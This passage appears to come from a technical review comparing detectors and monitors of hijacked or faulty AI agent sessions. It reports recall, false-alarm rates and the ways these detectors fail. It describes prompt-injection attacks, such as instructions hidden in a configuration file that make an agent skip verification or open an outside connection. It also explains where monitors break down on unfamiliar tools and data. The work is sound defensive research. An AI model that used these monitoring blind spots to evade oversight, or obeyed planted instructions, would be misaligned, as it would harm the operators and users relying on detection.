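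The detector that reads every word scored almost perfectly. But in both benchmarks, the text of attacked sessions differs in surface details from the text of normal ones, so such scores may partly reflect how the data were made.

### New tools

Abbasi and colleagues measured how familiar a set of sessions was to the detector by the share of tool calls that used tools seen in training. They hid some of the tool names in the AgentDrift test sessions to lower this share without changing anything else.

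When every name was hidden, the order of the three detectors reversed, with the ten behavioural features first and the neural network last. The AUROC of the detector with tool counts declined gradually, to 0.853 when 78% of calls went to known tools, 0.825 when 48% did and 0.787 when none did. Both of the more complex detectors lost their advantage somewhere between 78% and 48%, so the extra information stops helping by the time about half of an agent's calls go to new tools.

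False alarms increased even more. With every name hidden, the detector with tool counts flagged 66% of normal sessions, up from 19%, and the neural network flagged 74%, up from 4.5%.

The researchers also trained the detectors on four of the five AgentDrift fields and tested them on the fifth, whose tools were all new. The ten behavioural features did about as well as before in every field, while the neural network's AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.74. This test is extreme because an agent rarely replaces all its tools at once. A similar test on AgentDojo didn't consistently reproduce the reversal between the two simpler detectors, so the exact point where it occurs may not apply elsewhere.

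#### Why an unseen tool shifts every score

The detector with tool counts is a logistic regression, which calculates the log-odds of an attack as a weighted sum of the features. It first scales each tool's count by subtracting the average count in the training data and dividing by the typical spread. If a session uses only new tools, the count for every known tool is zero, which is below average. Together, these counts contribute the same amount to the log-odds in every such session.

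In the tests with a new field, that constant added between 1.65 and 1.90 to the log-odds, multiplying the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven. Tools had contributed that much in only 11% to 15% of the training sessions. The constant moved every session in the new field towards the alert threshold, whether or not the agent had been hijacked.

The ranking got worse because the detector had learned its weights for session length and the other behavioural features with tool counts also available. Without useful counts, those weights ranked sessions less well than the weights of the detector that never used tool names. The constant itself didn't make the ranking worse, because a constant doesn't change the order in which a detector ranks sessions.

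The neural network represents every unknown tool with one placeholder, which never appeared in its training data, so it never learned what the placeholder should mean. On the log-odds scale, normal sessions in the new fields scored on average 6.5 higher than those in training, compared with 0.5 higher in the ordinary test.

A baseline built only from normal sessions can have a similar problem. Suppose the consumer desk scores each session by adding up −ln(share) for its calls, where share is the fraction of baseline calls that went to that tool. A search adds 1.0, an escalation adds 3.2, and a typical four-call session scores about 5.5. The shop then introduces the apply_discount tool. If one call is added to each tool's count to avoid a share of zero, the new tool's share is about 1 in 40,000, and each call to it adds 10.6. An ordinary session with one discount would score about three times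 the current typical score.

The shop should therefore leave the new tool out of the session score at first and rely on the separate new-tool alert described earlier. Once it has reviewed enough sessions with discounts, it can add the tool to the baseline and set a new threshold.

#### What dropout repaired

Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed the reversal with dropout, which hides some of the input during training. For the neural network, they replaced each tool name with the unknown-tool placeholder 20% of the time. For the logistic regression, they added a second copy of the training data with all the tool counts set to zero. Both detectors could then learn to score sessions whose tools they didn't recognise.

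With every tool name hidden, the retrained neural network's AUROC was 0.794 instead of 0.674, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at all levels of familiarity. It did no worse when all the tools were known. The logistic regression with dropout ranked sessions in the new fields almost exactly as the logistic regression without tool names did.

Dropout made tool-based features much less harmful where the tools were new, but it didn't make them useful. In all five new fields, the retrained neural network still had a slightly lower AUROC than the ten behavioural features alone. This supports the earlier advice to include some features that don't name tools.

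The shop can't apply dropout to a simple baseline, which has no training step, but it can use the same idea as a test. It can rename one tool in its held-back normal sessions, score those sessions again and count how many now exceed the threshold. If renaming search_kb produces hundreds of false alerts, the shop needs to adjust the baseline before a software update renames a tool.

#### Why recalibration helped only in part

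An operator could try to solve the problem by setting a new threshold based on recent sessions. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from each new field. They chose the threshold that returned the share of sessions with alerts to its original level, which doesn't require anyone to decide which sessions are faulty.

Recalibration lowered the average false-positive rate of the logistic regression with tool counts from 50–72%, depending on the field, to 22–31%. The neural network did worse, with its recall falling to 12–27% at 2% prevalence.

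A new threshold changes how many sessions raise an alert, but not how the detector ranks them. In the new fields, the neural network gave many normal sessions higher scores than attacked ones, so a threshold strict enough to bring alerts back to their old level also missed most of the attacks. Recalibration can keep the number of alerts manageable, but the detector may catch fewer attacks than it used to.

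Thresholds can also fail when the detector has no blank inputs. One of the detectors converted the full text of each step into an embedding, so it could process a new tool's name like any other text. It ranked sessions well in all five new fields, with AUROCs of 0.90 or more. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three fields, and its recall fell from 80% to 62% in one of the other two and to 35% in the other. A team therefore needs to check its threshold on its own recent sessions, whatever features its detector uses.

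### A different benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. Every AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The logistic regression with tool counts flagged 22.4% of normal sessions and 22.5% of attacked ones.

Detectors of the same types scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when the researchers trained them on some AgentDojo tasks and tested them on others, so AgentDojo itself wasn't too difficult. But the two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, types of attack and definition of a successful attack, so the study can't show which difference caused the failure. It also tested transfer in only one direction, and AgentDojo had few normal sessions.

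AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did much better, with AUROCs of about 0.93 on AgentDojo. It has a language model read the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and judge whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. It doesn't use a baseline. Meta had already evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo, so this result may be somewhat optimistic.

Even this monitor would often raise too many false alerts. At 2% prevalence on AgentDojo, its precision would be about 10% with Llama 3.3 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The second figure is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, the same model reached only 5%. A shop could still use such a monitor alongside a baseline, since it can flag actions that are common but unrelated to the customer's request.

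Nearly all the trained detectors in this study learned from labelled attacks, so the results apply only indirectly to baselines learned from normal operation alone. Prevalence affects precision in the same way for both. The detectors' failure on a second benchmark is less directly relevant, because an operator would normally build a baseline from its own agent's sessions. It is still a good reason to distrust a detector trained on somebody else's agents.

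### Profiles learned from normal sessions

#### TraceAegis

*TraceAegis*, the closest published test of a profile like the shop's, used two simulated agents. One takes a patient's symptoms, looks up which hospital departments to recommend and fetches their checklists. The other handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer.

The system first arranges the tools in levels, based on their order in normal sessions. The tool that looks up symptoms comes before the one that recommends departments, which comes before the departments' own tools. Tools on the same level may appear in any order, so a patient with ankle pain and anxiety can get the orthopaedic checklist before or after the psychiatric one. The system then splits each session into short paths that run down the levels. For each type of path, a language model writes a rule about when that path is appropriate, such as "knee or arm pain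 leads to orthopaedics".

In a new session, the system checks whether each path has occurred before. If all of them have, a language model checks whether their conditions hold. Calling the orthopaedic tool before looking up the symptoms would fail the first check. Sending someone with back pain to psychiatry would pass the first check but fail the second.

The benchmark has 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each agent. Half of the abnormal sessions contain a new sequence of calls, and the other half follow a familiar sequence with the wrong content. About half of the test set was abnormal. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the system caught 96% of abnormal sessions for the clinic agent and 93% for the purchasing agent. We calculate from the reported figures that it wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 normal sessions for the clinic agent and 21 for the purchasing agent. If 2% of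 sessions were abnormal, 37% of the sessions it flagged for the clinic agent would be abnormal, and 21% for the purchasing agent.

The profile improved detection. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 caught only 78% of abnormal clinic sessions, at slightly lower precision. Splitting sessions into short paths mattered most. Without that step, precision for the clinic agent fell from 97% to 65%, because the rules mixed up visits to different departments. The choice of language model also made a large difference. We calculate that with the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the system wrongly flagged 36% of normal clinic sessions.

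These agents are easier to profile than many others, because the clinic agent follows a fixed workflow and both agents have tools that naturally form levels. The system would have much less structure to learn from an agent that can search, reply and search again in any order. The profile also never discards a relationship between tools once it has found one, so if a faulty session gets into the normal history, its sequence will stay acceptable until somebody rebuilds the profile.

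#### Skynet

In *Skynet*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a more complex detector on 4,494 normal sessions and no faulty ones. It turns each session into a graph. The points are steps, and the lines show which step came first, which agent delegated work to another and where data went. One neural network then summarises what each step does, and another summarises how the steps are connected.

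The networks learn from altered copies of normal sessions. Some copies contain harmless changes, such as swapping two independent steps, and the networks learn to treat them as similar to the original. Others break a rule, for example by making an agent act outside its role or repeat a step too often, and the networks learn to separate them from the original. The detector then groups the normal sessions into 150 clusters and scores each new session by its distance from the nearest cluster.

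The researchers tested the detector on 562 other normal sessions and 808 faulty ones from three benchmarks. It caught all 111 faulty sessions from Agent-SafetyBench, all 200 from AgentErrorBench and 83% of the 497 from ATBench, for an overall recall of 89%. It also flagged five of the normal sessions, a false-positive rate of 0.89%. If 2% of sessions were faulty, its precision would be about 67%, far above most of the results in this section. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on only five false alerts. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.1%, which corresponds to a precision of 86% down to 46%.

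A more serious problem is that the normal and faulty sessions came from different datasets. The normal ones all came from agents doing simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. The detector may therefore have been reacting to an unfamiliar dataset rather than to faults. Its perfect recall on two of the benchmarks fits this explanation, especially since several simpler detectors also caught nearly all the faulty sessions there.

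According to Zavrak, ATBench also contains 503 safe sessions, so Zhang and colleagues could have run a fairer test by scoring these as normal examples. Zavrak trained detectors on labelled examples of both the safe and unsafe sessions, and the best one caught only 61% of the unsafe sessions and wrongly flagged 21% of the safe ones. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison isn't proof, but it is hard to believe that a detector without labels could do so much better on the same attacks if it had to separate them from normal sessions of the same kind.

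The detector also did worse on some types of problem than its overall result suggests. On ATBench, it caught every session with a malicious tool, but only 74% of those in which planted text redirected the agent and 76% of those in which the agent simply made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues say the last two kinds of session most closely resemble normal ones, and suggest adding content checks.

When the researchers replaced the 150 clusters with a single average of normal behaviour, recall fell from 95% to 66%. (The full detector's recall was higher in this experiment than in the main test because the researchers ran it separately.) A faulty session can be close to the average of several kinds of normal work without resembling any one of them. This supports the earlier advice to keep separate profiles for work that differs a lot.

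There is weaker evidence that the paper's deliberately flawed training copies improve detection. According to the method section, recall collapses for some problems when random changes replace those copies. But in the reported experiment, leaving the copies out only reduced overall recall from 95% to 91% and raised the false-positive rate from 0.7% to 1.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested *TraceAegis* on their data. It caught 96% of the faulty sessions from Agent-SafetyBench and 95% from AgentErrorBench, but only 35% from ATBench. Its false-positive rate was 3.4%. They gave it the graphs built for their own detector instead of its usual logs, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Even so, good results on two agents with orderly workflows don't guarantee good results on a wider range of tasks.

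### Detectors trained on labelled problems

An operator with labelled examples of faults can train a detector to recognise them directly. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for mistakes that an agent makes without any attacker. They took successful sessions in mathematics, reasoning, coding, web browsing and simulated household tasks, changed a step in the middle of each, and had a language model continue from the error. Some changes made the agent fail, others made it repeat itself or take a detour, and others made it carry on when the task was impossible or already finished.

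This gave them over 60,000 sessions, half of them faulty, and a record of exactly where each fault began. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest. It had a precision of 83% and a recall of 82%, compared with a recall of 69% before fine-tuning. It also identified the faulty step in 54% of cases, up from 6%, which could save a reviewer a lot of reading.

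When the researchers left household tasks out of the training data, the model detected faults in them almost as well as when it had trained on them, but its success at finding the faulty step fell from 53% to 38%. This is more encouraging than the failed transfer from AgentDrift to AgentDojo. However, the researchers used the same procedure to create the faults in every field, so the model may have learned to recognise their inserted errors without being able to recognise natural ones.

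In Zavrak's study of attacks, the best detector was also one of the simplest. It took the average and maximum values of the embeddings of a session's arguments and responses, then classified the result with a large set of decision trees. Its AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.917 for the best neural network that also used the connections between calls. For attacks that mostly change content, a shop would therefore gain more from logging arguments safely than from building a complicated model of the session.

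Zavrak also tested whether it helps to train a neural network on normal sessions before showing it labelled attacks, and found no reliable advantage. With a tenth of the labels, the network with this extra training reached an AUROC of 0.69 on the main dataset, compared with 0.80 for one trained on the labels alone. This suggests that learning how normal sessions vary doesn't automatically reveal the differences that matter for detecting attacks, though the experiment didn't test a detector trained only on normal sessions.

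The table compares the main results. The precision column is our own calculation for 2% prevalence, except for the figure from Abbasi and colleagues.

| Detector | Training data | Problems in the test data | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceAegis*, clinic agent | Normal sessions | 50% | 96% | 3.3% | 37% |
| *TraceAegis*, purchasing agent | Normal sessions | 50% | 93% | 7.0% | 21% |
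| Zhang and colleagues, three benchmarks combined | Normal sessions | 59% | 89% | 0.9% | 67% |
| Zavrak, decision trees | Labelled attacks | 86% | 93% | 7.1% | 21% |
| Liu and colleagues, fine-tuned model | Labelled mistakes | 50% | 82% | about 17% | about 9% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, neural network | Labelled attacks | 50% | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |

The detectors can't be ranked from this table, because each row involves different agents and problems. At 2% prevalence, most alerts would be false in every row except the third, where normal and faulty sessions came from different sources. A precision of 20% to 40% can still be useful. A team might accept reading three to five flagged sessions to find each hijacked one if a single wrong payment costs enough.

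### Drift and live use

All five studies test whether a detector can identify individual faulty sessions, not whether a measure such as PSI can detect a gradual change in an agent's behaviour over many weeks. There is less evidence on gradual change. Researchers have applied PSI to multi-agent systems, as in the Bayesian-network study mentioned earlier. But the tests by Singh and Rath used census records and simulated workflows, so neither gives a detection rate for PSI on a deployed agent.

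The five studies also contain almost no evidence from live operation. The closest is a test of *TraceAegis* at a technology company, on an agent the company used to find security flaws in software. The agent normally collects background information, prepares it, analyses the code, checks its findings by running the software and then writes a report. The company's testers hid instructions in a configuration file the agent read. In some sessions, the instructions made it write the report before checking its findings. In others, they replaced an ordinary web address with a script that opened an outside connection.

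The system caught 132 of 140 such sessions, or 94%. It also found 14 clearly malicious instructions among 1,087 tool responses, though the paper doesn't state how many there were to find. The agent was real, but the testers designed the attacks and ran them in an isolated environment. The agent's five stages also had a fixed order, so a change in that order was unusually easy to detect. The paper doesn't report a false-positive rate for this test, so it's unclear how many ordinary sessions the company's staff would have had to read to find the 132 attacks.
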